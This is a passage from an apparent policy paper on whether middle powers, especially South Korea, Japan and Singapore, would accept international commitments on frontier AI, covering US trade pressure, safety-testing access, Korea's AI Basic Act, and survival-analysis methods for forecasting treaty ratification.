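Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax on 27 June 2025, three days before the first payments were due, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. Its parliamentary budget office had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or about C$1.4 billion a year. Canadian companies sell roughly C$600 billion of goods a year to the United States. If they had absorbed an extra 1% tariff, it would have cost them C$6 billion a year, about four times what the tax would have raised.

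Other governments resisted longer. Britain kept its digital services tax in a trade deal that May, though in December the United States paused a separate technology agreement, reportedly in part over British digital rules. The EU promised in August to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" but kept its main digital laws. Its obligations for developers of general-purpose AI had begun to apply earlier that month. These differences fit how much each economy depended on exports to the United States, which took about three-quarters of Canada's goods exports but only about a fifth of the EU's.

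The EU's experience does not show that Washington will tolerate strict AI rules, because rules place little burden on companies until regulators enforce them. Fining a company or barring a model from the market would test Washington's tolerance much more.

### Britain's access to unreleased models

Access to the models became a source of pressure in 2026, first with the June cut-off and then in a dispute over testing. Britain's AISI had normally tested the leading American models before their release, but it did not get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had access to that model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

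Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their next models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior official said this was the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies". Washington seems to have been claiming the right to test models first, and there is little sign that it was punishing Britain for a particular policy.

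The US government reversed the request within weeks. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reported the reversal on 11 October and described it as a softer stance on international safety work. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the reversal. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that, when asked whether it would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

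Britain regained access without publicly giving up Burnham's plan to broker a global AI agreement. According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, the agreement would be the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency, even though Trump had said he would resist attempts to rein in the technology. Washington evidently tolerated a friendly government talking about global rules, at least before anyone had spelled out what those rules would be.

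The dispute also exposed a problem with the kind of joint-testing pledge suggested earlier. If Britain had made one, a long American block could have put it in breach through no fault of its own. Drafters would need an exception for models that a developer or its government withholds. But that exception would let Washington suspend much of the agreement without being a party to it.

### China's offers

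China has mostly tried to attract other countries with institutions of its own. It published a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai, and Xi Jinping later promoted it at APEC. The offer emphasises shared development and help for poorer countries, and a middle power could accept it without limiting any company's training runs.

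American allies have joined a Chinese-led body against Washington's wishes before. In 2015 the Obama administration discouraged them from joining the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Australia and South Korea became founding members anyway, while Japan stayed out and Canada joined later. Membership brought these countries a share in a new lender and contracts for companies, and required their armed forces to give up nothing.

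An AI organisation that held conferences and trained officials could probably attract allied members in the same way. One that shared advanced models or chips would find this harder, because members might expose American technology to China and lose access to it. China's proposals are therefore weak evidence of whether middle powers would accept binding limits. They may make such limits less likely if governments can show an interest in AI governance by joining a body that requires very little.

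### Whether alignment explains the Call for Control

Two NATO members, Finland and Norway, started the Call for Control, and American allies signed it about as often as other middle powers did. Few allies should have signed if governments had followed Washington's lead. Of the twelve middle powers compared earlier, seven have mutual-defence treaties with the United States: South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, the UK, France and Germany. Three of these seven were on the first list of signatories, as were three of the other five. Press reports added France within days, which brings the share to 57% of the allies, compared with 60% of the others.

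Alliance status therefore explains almost nothing in this small group. Looser alignment explains little more, since Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the Call and the Pax Silica declaration. Alignment may still have mattered to particular governments. Britain had a reason not to annoy Washington, because it was trying to act as a broker while its institute was losing access to American models, but there is no evidence that this is why it was missing from the first list.

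The Call is also a poor test of great-power pressure because it imposes no duties. Japan endorsed statements about the horrors of nuclear war for years, then voted against negotiating a ban. By 2024 about 70 countries had ratified the nuclear-ban treaty, fewer than half the number that had endorsed the humanitarian initiative. If the Call leads to a treaty, some of its signatories will probably decline to join, and countries that depend on American models or chips should be the most likely to stay out.

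### What opposition blocks and what it tolerates

In the arms cases, allies accepted commitments that Washington disliked if the commitments mainly governed the allies' own conduct and left the alliance working. They refused when joining would have meant losing a protection they could not replace. The table applies this pattern to AI. Its judgements are inferences, and its second column corresponds roughly to the penalty *r* in the coalition model.

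| Commitment | What Washington could withhold, or would lose | Likely result for an American ally |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statement on oversight | Very little | Tolerated |
| Incident reports between governments | Some secrecy about American models | Mostly tolerated, since Washington now wants reports from developers too |
| Limits on frontier training at home | Little, if the ally has no frontier developer | Tolerated, but does little to reduce the danger |
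| Joint tests of unreleased models | The models | Possible only while Washington allows access |
| Refusing to admit untested models | American companies' sales | Contested: a large market might hold out, a small one probably would not |
| Chip embargo against the United States | Trade, models and possibly military protection | Blocked |

American opposition is thus most effective against the commitments that would most restrain American developers. This supports the view that a demanding treaty needs the United States, but it is not a reason to wait for Washington before starting on incident reports.

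The pattern could change as AI becomes more important. The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) warns that American and Chinese dominance of AI will deepen smaller nations' dangerous dependence. If armies come to rely on American models, even a testing rule could put an ally's defence at risk, and governments that could have accepted the rule in 2026 might refuse it a few years later.

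The NPT suggests that the United States could bring many of its allies into an agreement if it ever wanted them to accept limits, though it would need to offer something specific. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, point out that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies help members with peaceful uses, and suggest that an AI agreement could share safe applications. Canada succeeded with Park by making a more specific offer, a reactor he wanted and could not easily replace. Access to the best models or chips could be a similar incentive. But Park kept his weapons programme after ratifying, so an ally that joined to get chips would need to be inspected as much as any other member.

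## South Korea, with Japan and Singapore for comparison

South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 to get a reactor it could not buy elsewhere. It now supplies memory chips that others cannot easily replace. Its government wants the country to rank third in AI, behind the United States and China. Officials support international work on testing and safety but refuse to slow AI development at home. South Korea would probably take years to join a treaty, even one its officials liked.

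### What Seoul wants from AI

President Lee Jae Myung presented his plans in San Francisco in July 2026, in a speech known as the San Francisco AI Declaration. It is separate from the Pax Silica declaration of November. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Broadcom sat on stage with the leaders of Samsung, SK and Hyundai. The Korea Herald reports that Lee promised to make South Korea "an indispensable core country in the global AI supply chain" and a reliable source of memory chips.

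In late June, South Korea's government announced three investment "megaprojects" in semiconductors, AI data centres and physical AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. It wants chip factories in several regions so that a disruption in one place would not stop production everywhere. It also plans to launch a project by the end of 2026 to bring AI to the country's roughly 50 million people through public administration, welfare and education.

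Lee called for more responsible AI development and said no country had a perfect answer yet. The Korea Herald's account mentions no testing rule, reporting duty or limit on training. That is unsurprising, since Lee was trying to attract investment from the companies such rules would affect.

These plans make some international commitments much harder for Seoul to accept than others. Sharing incident reports would not hurt the chip industry, but a cap on chip production or a low limit on training would conflict directly with the megaprojects.

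South Korea also has to consider both great powers. The United States keeps about 28,500 troops in the country. China and the United States are also South Korea's two largest export markets, buying about 18% and 17% of its goods exports in 2025.

At a roundtable on 28 October 2026, former national security adviser Kim Sung-han suggested cooperating with China on consumer AI but not on military or other critical technologies. He thought Seoul would have to agree on the boundary with Washington first, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea urged to engage with both US, China on AI*. Lim Jong-in, a former presidential adviser on cybersecurity, saw opportunities for Korean memory, power equipment and energy storage as Washington pushed China out of its supply chains. But he warned that China might retaliate, as it did after South Korea agreed in 2016 to host THAAD, an American missile-defence system.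 That time, China restricted group tours and closed most of the Chinese stores of Lotte, the Korean company that had provided the site.

Lim also roughly estimated that the United States has 50% of the world's capacity to develop frontier models, China has 40% and all other countries share the remaining 10%. On this estimate, South Korea would have less than a quarter of China's capacity even if it reached third place, and that ambition is realistic only because the competition for third place is weak.

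### What officials have said

Lee's most favourable statement on international rules is also the oldest, from 24 September 2025. Chairing a UN Security Council debate on AI, he compared the technology to nuclear weapons, which had been the UN's main concern at its founding. "Now it is time to explore new governance structures," he said, according to TRT World. He did not say what powers these structures should have, so the speech is compatible with anything from a yearly conference to an inspectorate.

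On 12 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for the industry to slow down. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon replied four days later that South Korea "cannot afford" to slow AI development. The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* quotes him as saying that a country already ahead can adjust its pace, but one that is catching up and also has to create new markets is in a different position. He added that work on safety and trust should advance alongside the technology.

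The National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates the government's AI policy, held a seminar on the question on 1 October. Its vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, accepted that AI had become more dangerous but said South Korea needed safe frontier capability to reach the top three, according to 박 (2026), in *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안*. In response to calls for a slower pace, the committee proposed speeding up verification and control even more than development.

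Other speakers disagreed about how adequate this would be. 서 (2026), in *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"...'속도조절'은 후순위*, reports three of their arguments:

- Kim Sung-hoon, head of the AI company Upstage, said a slowdown at home would make the gap with the big foreign companies permanent. South Korea should first acquire AI that can improve itself and only then consider pacing, in line with global trends.
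- Choi Dae-seon, who directs an AI safety centre at Soongsil University, said the categories in existing law could not deal with models whose uses and behaviour are so hard to predict.
- Lee Han-ul of the security company AIM Intelligence wanted South Korea to be able to evaluate and control models independently, while also working with other countries.

Kim's proposal would not help supporters of a treaty against superintelligence, because self-improving AI is the step they most want to prevent. Kim has an obvious commercial interest because he runs a company that builds models, but he ranks his priorities similarly to the committee.

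The head of South Korea's AI safety institute, Kim Myung-joo, wants the country to help decide on restrictions instead of merely being subject to them. He thinks this requires both frontier technology and the ability to evaluate it, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 안전도 '그들만의 리그'…기술 가진 자가 규칙 만든다*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a joint standards body at the time, which made exclusion a more concrete risk. The institute's resources fall far short of this ambition. The day before that article, the same news site reported that South Korea had six safety-evaluation staff.

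Lee can want new international structures while his minister rejects a slowdown, because such a structure might only test models and share warnings. At least for now, they have rejected any rule that would stop South Korea from catching up, but they have not ruled out every binding rule.

### The missing signature on the Call for Control

By mid-November 2026 there was no sign that South Korea had endorsed the Call for Control, though it may have done so quietly, since nine countries joined after the launch. There was also no sign of an official reason for its absence from the first list, and Korean news reports at the time did not explain it. 세계일보's *오픈AI “韓 등 포함 국제 표준을* covered the Call together with a proposal in which OpenAI named South Korea among ten countries whose safety institutes could help write international standards.

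Bae's refusal to slow down is a weak explanation for why South Korea did not sign the Call, although he published it only five days earlier. The Call does not ask anyone to slow down, as SBS's *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져* pointed out to Korean viewers, and it says that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. A government that wanted to catch up safely could have signed it without contradicting itself.

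Timing may have mattered more. South Korea's ministries can decide late, as they did on another pledge in November. Türkiye, which presided over the COP31 climate conference, was promoting an Antalya AI Pledge and had planned a high-level event for 16 November. South Korea's climate and science ministries were still consulting in the final days and agreed to join only on 12 November, according to 김 (2026), in *한국도 ‘AI 서약’ 동참키로… 국제사회에 의사 전달*. The government informed Türkiye and the UN's telecommunications agency the next day. If the Call went through a similar process, Seoul could easily have missed the launch.

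Slow coordination is a much weaker explanation for why South Korea did not sign in the following eight weeks, when the Call remained open. By then it had already joined both the Antalya pledge and the Pax Silica declaration. Seoul may have seen little to gain from a statement that neither great power had signed, or it may have disliked the demand for mandatory pre-release testing, which would also apply to its own developers. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

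The Pax Silica declaration shows how South Korea can limit the diplomatic damage from signing an agreement. Its second vice foreign minister, Kim Jin-a, signed in person, and a source familiar with the declaration then stressed to Korea JoongAng Daily that the text did not single out China. South Korea could therefore help Washington protect its supply chains without formally joining anything against China, its largest customer, though Beijing might not accept the distinction.

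### What the AI Basic Act already requires

South Korea has more binding AI law than most middle powers. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, supports the industry but also requires companies, for example, to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and to take extra care with "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care, energy and hiring. The Act exempts AI that serves only national defence or security.

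Article 32 contains the most relevant safety duties. It covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold set in the implementing decree and also used in California's law. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results of this work to the science ministry. The article sets no deadline for reporting individual incidents to the government.

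The threshold is far above what Korean companies have needed so far. Upstage's Solar Open, one of the country's largest homegrown models when it came out around the start of 2026, uses about 12 billion parameters for each token, the small piece of text that a model processes at one time. Upstage trained it on almost 20 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives

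6 × (1.2 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) ≈ 1.4 × 10^24 operations.

A model would need about 70 times as much computing to reach the Korean threshold, so in practice Article 32 applies mainly to foreign developers, if it applies to anyone. The duties therefore place little burden on Korean industry, but this also leaves the government with little experience of enforcing them against a company it wants to protect.

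Enforcement is weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and a company that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so the first fine could come no earlier than January 2027. A fine that small would hardly matter to a developer that earns billions, though an order to suspend its service or damage to its reputation might matter more.

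The Act still makes some treaty duties easier to accept. Foreign companies above certain sizes must appoint a representative in South Korea, which gives the ministry someone to ask for documents. A new incident-reporting duty could build on the monitoring that Article 32 already requires. The safety institute, which opened in November 2024, could receive the reports and pass them to its foreign partners. It would need more than six evaluators to make much use of them itself.

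### From a signature to a binding treaty

South Korea's president concludes and ratifies treaties, but Article 60 of the constitution requires the National Assembly's consent for several kinds, including those that restrict sovereignty, concern important international organisations, impose a large financial burden or deal with matters that need legislation. Once in force, a treaty has the same effect as domestic law.

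Most binding commitments on frontier AI would need consent under at least one of these headings. Foreign inspections of chip factories would probably count as a restriction on sovereignty, and new duties for companies would need legislation. A non-binding arrangement between safety institutes would not need a vote. South Korea could therefore join a semi-binding scheme for incident reports much faster than a treaty with the same text.

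A government with a majority should be able to get the votes, because the Assembly decides by a simple majority of the members present, as long as more than half of its members attend. Lee's party won a majority in 2024, and the next general election is due in April 2028. Legal preparation takes longer, because ministries usually want the necessary laws in place before the country is bound.

South Korea can be slow to join binding treaties, as it has been with the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty. The convention opened for signature in 2001, but South Korea did not ask to join until October 2022. The Council of Europe invited it in June 2023. The convention requires that investigators be able to make companies preserve electronic data quickly, and Korean law had no suitable procedure. South Korea was still not a party in mid-2025.

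If the Framework Convention on AI entered into force on 1 July 2027 and South Korea applied that day, it would accede in March 2030, assuming the invitation again took eight months and the domestic work two years. After the three-month wait, the treaty would bind South Korea from July 2030. Lee's single five-year term ends a month earlier, so his successor's government would have to comply with the treaty.

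This schedule could be too slow or too fast. The legal work could be lighter because the Framework Convention lets each party choose most of its own measures, and the AI Basic Act may already cover several of them. But two years is a lower bound from the cybercrime case, and the example assumes that Seoul applies at once, though it would have little reason to hurry to join a convention with no specific duties on frontier models.

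Public opinion is unlikely to speed this up. In a 25-country Pew Research Center survey in early 2025, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with a median of 34% and half of Americans. South Korea's share was the lowest of any country surveyed. Pew did not ask about a treaty on frontier AI, and people who are enthusiastic about AI can still want strict safety rules. The survey also predates the incidents of 2026. Even so, the results suggest that promoting AI would please more Korean voters than promising to restrain it.

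### Why Japan and Singapore made different choices

Japan signed the Framework Convention but was not on the Call's first list, while Singapore signed the Call but could not yet join the convention. All three countries signed the Pax Silica declaration. The difference over the convention is the easiest to explain. Japan was one of eleven states outside the Council of Europe that helped negotiate it, so it could sign without an invitation. Five of the eleven were Latin American, and Schwab and colleagues point out that none came from Southeast Asia or the East Asian mainland.

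Japan's signature of the Framework Convention is weaker evidence of eagerness to be bound than it seems. Japan signed the Budapest Convention on the day it opened in November 2001, and its parliament approved the treaty in 2004. But parliament didn't pass the laws needed to carry it out until 2011, and Japan ratified in July 2012, more than ten years after signing. If Japan moves as slowly on the Framework Convention, South Korea could start later and still become a party first.

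Japan also has its own channel for AI diplomacy, the Hiroshima AI Process, which it began in 2023 while chairing the G7. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and governments that support the process meet in a Friends Group. According to the Norwegian government's *Japanese/Norwegian B2B conference on industrial AI*, Norway sent a delegation to one of the group's meetings in Tokyo. Norway later helped start the Call, so it evidently doesn't see the two efforts as rivals. Japan's reasons for staying off the Call's first list are as unclear as South Korea's.

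Explaining Singapore's decision the day after the launch, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong wrote that he wanted AI to benefit Singaporeans, but that its risks crossed borders and effective safeguards would need international cooperation. Singapore was the only country in East or Southeast Asia on the first list. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* wrongly called it the only Asian country involved; Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates also signed.

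| | South Korea | Japan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence treaty with the United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| Helped draft the Framework Convention | No | Yes | No |
| Own models | Wants to rank third in the world | Builds general models and models for robots | Mostly adapts models to regional languages |
| General AI law | Yes, with small fines | Yes, without fines | No |
| AI diplomacy of its own | Co-hosted the 2024 Seoul summit, led an AI initiative in APEC | Hiroshima AI Process | Proposed a pilot for incident reports after signing the Call |

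A defence treaty with the United States and an ambition to build AI models were not enough, even together, to keep a country from signing the Call. Canada and Australia are American allies, Canada also has the AI developer Cohere, and both countries signed. The treaties and ambitions may still have made South Korea and Japan more cautious. Those two countries have both and were not among the first signatories, while Singapore has neither and signed.

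South Korea was not on the list even though it has the strictest AI law of the three, but Singapore was, with no general AI law. A government without such a law may find it easier to endorse "mandatory" testing because it has not yet had to argue with its companies about what that means. The three countries differ in at least five ways, so comparing them cannot show which factor determined who was on the list.

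Singapore's size probably gave it the strongest positive reason to endorse the Call. A city-state cannot expect to influence frontier developers alone, and Singapore has long relied on international rules to protect it from larger countries. South Korea has memory chips to bargain with and can hope for a private understanding with Washington. That makes general statements less valuable to Seoul, but it should not make practical cooperation with Singapore harder. South Korea could join Wong's pilot for incident reports without endorsing the Call.

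### Which commitments look acceptable to Seoul

The ranking below starts with the commitment that looks most acceptable to South Korea. It is a judgement based on the country's interests, statements and law, and the middle of the order is less certain than either end. It omits an embargo on memory chips for American customers because South Korea's alliance with the United States makes that close to unthinkable.

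| Rank | Commitment | Evidence that Seoul might accept | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Share reports of serious AI incidents with other governments | Agreed to similar cooperation at the Seoul summit; large developers must already monitor incidents | No deadline in law for reporting each incident |
| 2 | Run agreed tests with other institutes and share the results | The strategy committee's emphasis on verification | Few staff, and access depends on foreign companies |
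| 3 | Protect chips and models against theft | Signed the Pax Silica declaration | Possible Chinese retaliation |
| 4 | Join the Framework Convention | Flexible duties, some already in the AI Basic Act | Not yet open to Seoul, then a slow procedure |
| 5 | Require independent tests before a model's release | Article 32 already requires risk assessment | Pressure from Washington and Korean developers |
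| 6 | Admit foreign inspectors to chip factories and data centres | No direct evidence | Trade secrets, sovereignty and Assembly consent |
| 7 | Limit the size of training runs | Pacing "in line with global trends" has some support | Bae's and the strategy committee's refusal to slow down |

Incident reporting comes first because Seoul has already accepted a loose form of it. It co-hosted the 2024 summit at which governments agreed that their safety institutes would share information about models and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents", according to a UK government press release. A firm deadline for reporting incidents would go further. The ministry could start by forwarding whatever it learned, then change the law to require reports from companies. Incidents at Samsung or in the armed forces would be the hard cases, and Seoul would probably ask for a military exemption.

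Joint testing suits the government's strategy even better, since officials want the country to be known as a trustworthy evaluator. It comes second only because South Korea would find it harder to deliver. A binding promise to test two frontier models a year might take up most of the institute's capacity. Seoul may therefore accept a promise to share the results of tests it has done, but resist committing to a fixed number of tests.

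Protection against theft might have come first among South Korea's commitments if China were a smaller customer. South Korea already requires permission to export many advanced technologies, and its chipmakers have valuable secrets to protect. The Pax Silica working groups could turn this shared interest into common rules quite quickly. But if those rules named Chinese companies, South Korea would have to weigh American approval against the risk of another dispute with China like the one over THAAD.

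The first four commitments would do little to stop a dangerous model from being trained. Mandatory testing could do more, but Seoul's position on it is much less certain. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, Seoul promised Washington that its rules on digital services would not discriminate against American companies. A testing rule for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations would formally treat all nationalities alike, but nearly every developer it affected would be American or Chinese. Lowering the threshold to include Korean models would address the concern about discrimination, but Upstage and its competitors would object.

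South Korea has more to lose from inspections than most countries because of its chip factories. Samsung and SK Hynix would fear that inspectors could learn how they make their memory chips, especially if some of the inspectors were Chinese. As with the reactor in 1975, a specific offer might overcome this reluctance, such as guaranteed access to the foreign machines that memory makers need.

A limit on training conflicts most directly with what officials have said, but the level of the limit matters a lot. At 10^24 operations, as in the MIRI draft, it would ban a model the size of Solar Open. At 10^26, Korean developers could increase their training compute about 70-fold before reaching it. Bae's argument also leaves some room for a limit, because he objected to slowing down a country that is behind. If the United States and China accepted a verified limit at the frontier, South Korea could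 keep building below it and narrow the gap. The strongest opposition might then come from South Korea's memory chip makers, who would lose sales if American and Chinese companies bought fewer chips.

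## Estimating participation from treaty records

South Korea would probably accept incident reporting before a cap on training, but this ranking doesn't tell us how likely it is to join any commitment by a given date. Treaty records can help estimate that probability. Researchers can use the dates on which countries ratified hundreds of past treaties to estimate how fast countries join and what speeds them up or slows them down. These estimates are a reasonable starting point for forecasting whether countries will join a mild AI treaty, but they are a poor guide to whether countries will join a strict one.

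### Choosing what to count

A forecast that correctly predicts signature can still be wrong about ratification or compliance. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty seven years after signing it, and kept its nuclear weapons programme even after ratifying. Canada has signed the Framework Convention but not ratified it, so it would count as a success only in a study that measured signatures rather than ratifications.

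Most statistical studies record when a state becomes bound by a treaty. *A Comparison of International and Domestic Sources of Global Governance Dynamics* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2010) calls this "ratification" even when the state joined by accession. Its data don't show whether the state then complied.

A forecast should also name the state, the treaty and a date, as in "Japan will ratify the Framework Convention by the end of 2029." A forecast that "Japan will support AI governance" is too vague to test.

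### How survival analysis works

Political scientists study how long states stay outside a treaty using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment.

The **risk set** contains the states that could join at a given time but have not yet joined. South Korea is not in the risk set for the Framework Convention, because the Council of Europe can invite it only after the treaty enters into force. A researcher who included it would mistake this legal barrier for reluctance to join.

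A state that has not joined a treaty when the data end is **censored**. Japan ratified the Budapest Convention on cybercrime in 2012, more than ten years after signing it, so it would be censored in a study that ended in 2010. Dropping Japan from that study would make ratification look faster than it was, and counting it as a refusal would make ratification look less likely. Survival analysis includes the years Japan had waited by 2010 without assuming whether it would ever ratify.

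If the hazard, or rate of joining, stays at *h* per year, the chance that a state in the risk set joins within *t* years is

1 − exp(−*ht*).

A yearly hazard of 0.10 gives about a 26% chance of joining within three years. If a blocking factor, such as a tariff threat, halves the hazard to 0.05, the chance falls to about 14%. Over ten years, the same two hazards give 63% and 39%, so the blocking factor reduces the chance proportionally less over the longer period, because part of its effect is to delay joining rather than prevent it.

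If the hazard changes from year to year, the forecaster replaces *ht* with the sum of the yearly values. For example, if the hazard is 0.02 in each of the first two years and an AI accident raises it to 0.20 in the third, the sum is 0.24, which gives a chance of about 21%.

The Cox model, the standard way to estimate what changes the hazard, is

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) exp(*βx*).

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline hazard at time *t*, *x* is a characteristic of the state, and *β* measures the characteristic's effect. For the blocking factor, *x* is 1 if the state faces the threat and 0 if it doesn't, and *β* is about −0.69, because exp(−0.69) is about 0.5. The hazard ratio is exp(*β*). Verdier estimates that a superpower's defence guarantee raised the hazard of ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty by 71%, which is a hazard ratio of 1.71.

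To estimate *β*, researchers compare each state that ratifies with the others that could have ratified at that moment. Suppose three states remain and two of them face the tariff threat. Their relative hazards are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the unthreatened state has a 50% chance of ratifying next and each of the others has a 25% chance. Researchers choose the *β* that makes the actual order of ratifications most likely.

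The baseline hazard cancels out of this comparison, which makes the estimate easier. But the comparison only indicates who is likely to join first, so forecasting when countries will join requires estimating the baseline too. The basic model also assumes that a hazard ratio stays the same over time, but a threat that halves Canada's hazard under one American president might have no effect under the next.

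### What researchers found in earlier treaties

Bernauer and colleagues' 2010 study covers 180 countries and 255 environmental treaties that opened between 1950 and 2000. They define "environmental" broadly, so the list includes the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the post-Chernobyl convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. They conclude that a country's links with other countries influenced ratification more than domestic factors such as income and democracy did.

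The study's *Web Appendix* gives a country's baseline chance of ratifying a given treaty as 1.8% in the year it opened and 2.3% in each of the next two years, or about 6% over the three years. This is far below the 26% in the example, partly because many of the treaties were regional. An agreement on Baltic Sea salmon was formally open to every country, but most had no reason to join. The yearly chance also fell to about 1% from the fourth year after opening, so assuming a constant hazard can make late ratifications look too likely.

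Middle powers differ a lot from the average country in how many treaties they ratify. By the end of 2000, France and Germany had each ratified 132 of the 255 treaties, the UK 126, Brazil 58 and India 49, while the average country had ratified 35. A forecaster who used the average for France would probably be much too pessimistic. However, Europe has many regional treaties, which inflate the French and British totals.

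*The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification* (Spilker and Koubi, 2016) covers 162 countries and 220 treaties. It classifies a treaty as "hard" if it combines features such as precise obligations, monitoring and dispute settlement. Hard treaties had almost 24% lower odds of ratification than soft ones. Countries were also less likely to ratify if their legislatures had to approve treaties by a supermajority. The result for hard treaties is in some tension with the 2013 study by Bernauer and colleagues, in which dispute settlement by itself tended to attract members.

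The table applies the estimates from both studies to an invented baseline hazard of 0.10. The 24% figure is a change in odds, which is nearly the same as a change in the hazard when the yearly chance is small.

| Change | Hazard ratio | Chance of joining within three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 26% |
| The share of the region that has ratified rises by ten percentage points | About 1.34 | 33% |
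| Ten more countries have ratified | About 1.22 | 31% |
| The country trades twice as much relative to its economy | About 0.92 | 24% |
| The treaty is hard | About 0.76 | 20% |
| The country is in East Asia | 0.65 | 18% |

The last comparison is apparently with Europe. None of these factors makes joining certain or impossible, and several together could matter more than any one alone.

The result for trade is the opposite of what Putnam's argument about open economies would suggest. Bernauer and colleagues argue that most environmental treaties act like a tax on exports, so countries that trade a lot have more to lose. A limit on AI chip production might affect South Korea this way. A requirement to share incident reports would not act like an export tax, so Singapore's openness to trade should be less of an obstacle to its joining.

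Climate treaties allow a closer comparison between mild and strict commitments. The UN climate convention of 1992 mainly required countries to prepare plans and report their emissions, while the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for industrialised countries. Von Stein (2008), in *The International Law and Politics of Climate Change*, studied ratification of both and concluded that mild commitments attract many members, while stricter ones may deter the states whose practices least match them. Kyoto offered countries flexible ways to meet their obligations, but only one of the two she examined clearly had the expected effect on ratification.

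Yamagata, Yang and Galaskiewicz (2012), in *A contingency theory of policy innovation*, followed 166 countries from 1992 to 2008 and found that different factors predicted ratification of the 1992 UN climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol. Countries ratified the convention more readily if they had joined earlier environmental treaties or had offices of international environmental groups. They were less likely to ratify Kyoto if they were on the list of industrialised countries with targets, and more likely if they had greater political freedom.

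The Framework Convention is a weak basis for predicting who will join a treaty limiting frontier AI. It resembles the 1992 climate treaty more than Kyoto. A country could join the convention out of diplomatic habit, but it would probably give much more weight to its chip industry and military when deciding whether to accept training limits.

### Ratification by neighbours and partners

Governments may follow their neighbours because they learn from them, want to avoid standing alone, or fear losing trade to a competitor with lighter rules. The fear of losing trade should weaken once most competitors have joined. Yamagata and colleagues tested six kinds of tie between countries: shared membership of international organisations, diplomatic relations, distance, income, religion and language. All six helped predict which countries ratified Kyoto, but only shared membership and income helped predict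 ratification of the 1992 convention.

The six measures overlap because countries that are close together often belong to the same organisations and speak the same language. Yamagata and colleagues therefore had to add them to the model one at a time, so they could not show which tie mattered most. In Bernauer and colleagues' study, the share of regional neighbours that had ratified was a stable predictor, but the effect of the share among countries at a similar income level changed direction depending on the statistical method.

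A forecaster also has to decide which countries count as neighbours. Bernauer and colleagues divide the world into 13 regions and separate "Pacific OECD" from "Pacific Asia". Japan joined the OECD in 1964 and South Korea only in 1996, so the two may well be in different groups. If so, a model based on these regions might not capture how Japan's ratification of an AI treaty would influence South Korea.

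Countries can also join a treaty at the same time without copying one another. Canada and Japan both signed the Framework Convention on 11 February 2025, during the Paris AI summit, which could explain both signatures. If an AI accident frightened several governments into joining at once, a model could wrongly attribute their decisions to imitation and predict that one more ratification would bring in others.

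### Foreign-policy positions from UN votes

Researchers often use votes in the UN General Assembly to measure how similar governments' foreign policies are. The simplest measure is how often two countries vote the same way, but this depends on what the Assembly votes on. Suppose two countries disagree only about the Middle East. If 20 of 100 votes concern the region, they agree 80% of the time. If the number rises to 40, they agree 60% of the time, although neither government has changed its mind.

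*Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) places each country on a line that reflects its attitude to the US-led liberal international order. For each resolution, the model estimates the points on the line where countries switch from voting no to abstaining and from abstaining to voting yes. It then finds the country positions that best fit all the votes. Information about the content of resolutions keeps the scale comparable between years, so a country should not appear to move merely because the agenda has changed. The estimates cover 1946 to 2012, so a current forecast would need newer ones.

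A forecaster could put a country's position, or its distance from the United States, into the Cox model as *x*. This could be useful for human rights treaties, but the direction of the effect is unclear for AI. A government close to the liberal order might favour a treaty on democracy and the rule of law but avoid one on frontier AI if Washington opposed it. A coefficient estimated from older treaties could therefore have the wrong sign for an AI treaty.

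The positions probably also do little to explain differences among American allies, such as why Canada was on the first list of the Call for Control and Japan was not. UN votes are likely to help more in a study of all 193 UN members than in a forecast for a dozen middle powers.

### The Framework Convention as a small dataset

In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 20 states and the EU as signatories of the Framework Convention, the same total that the Council of Europe gave when Albania signed in June.

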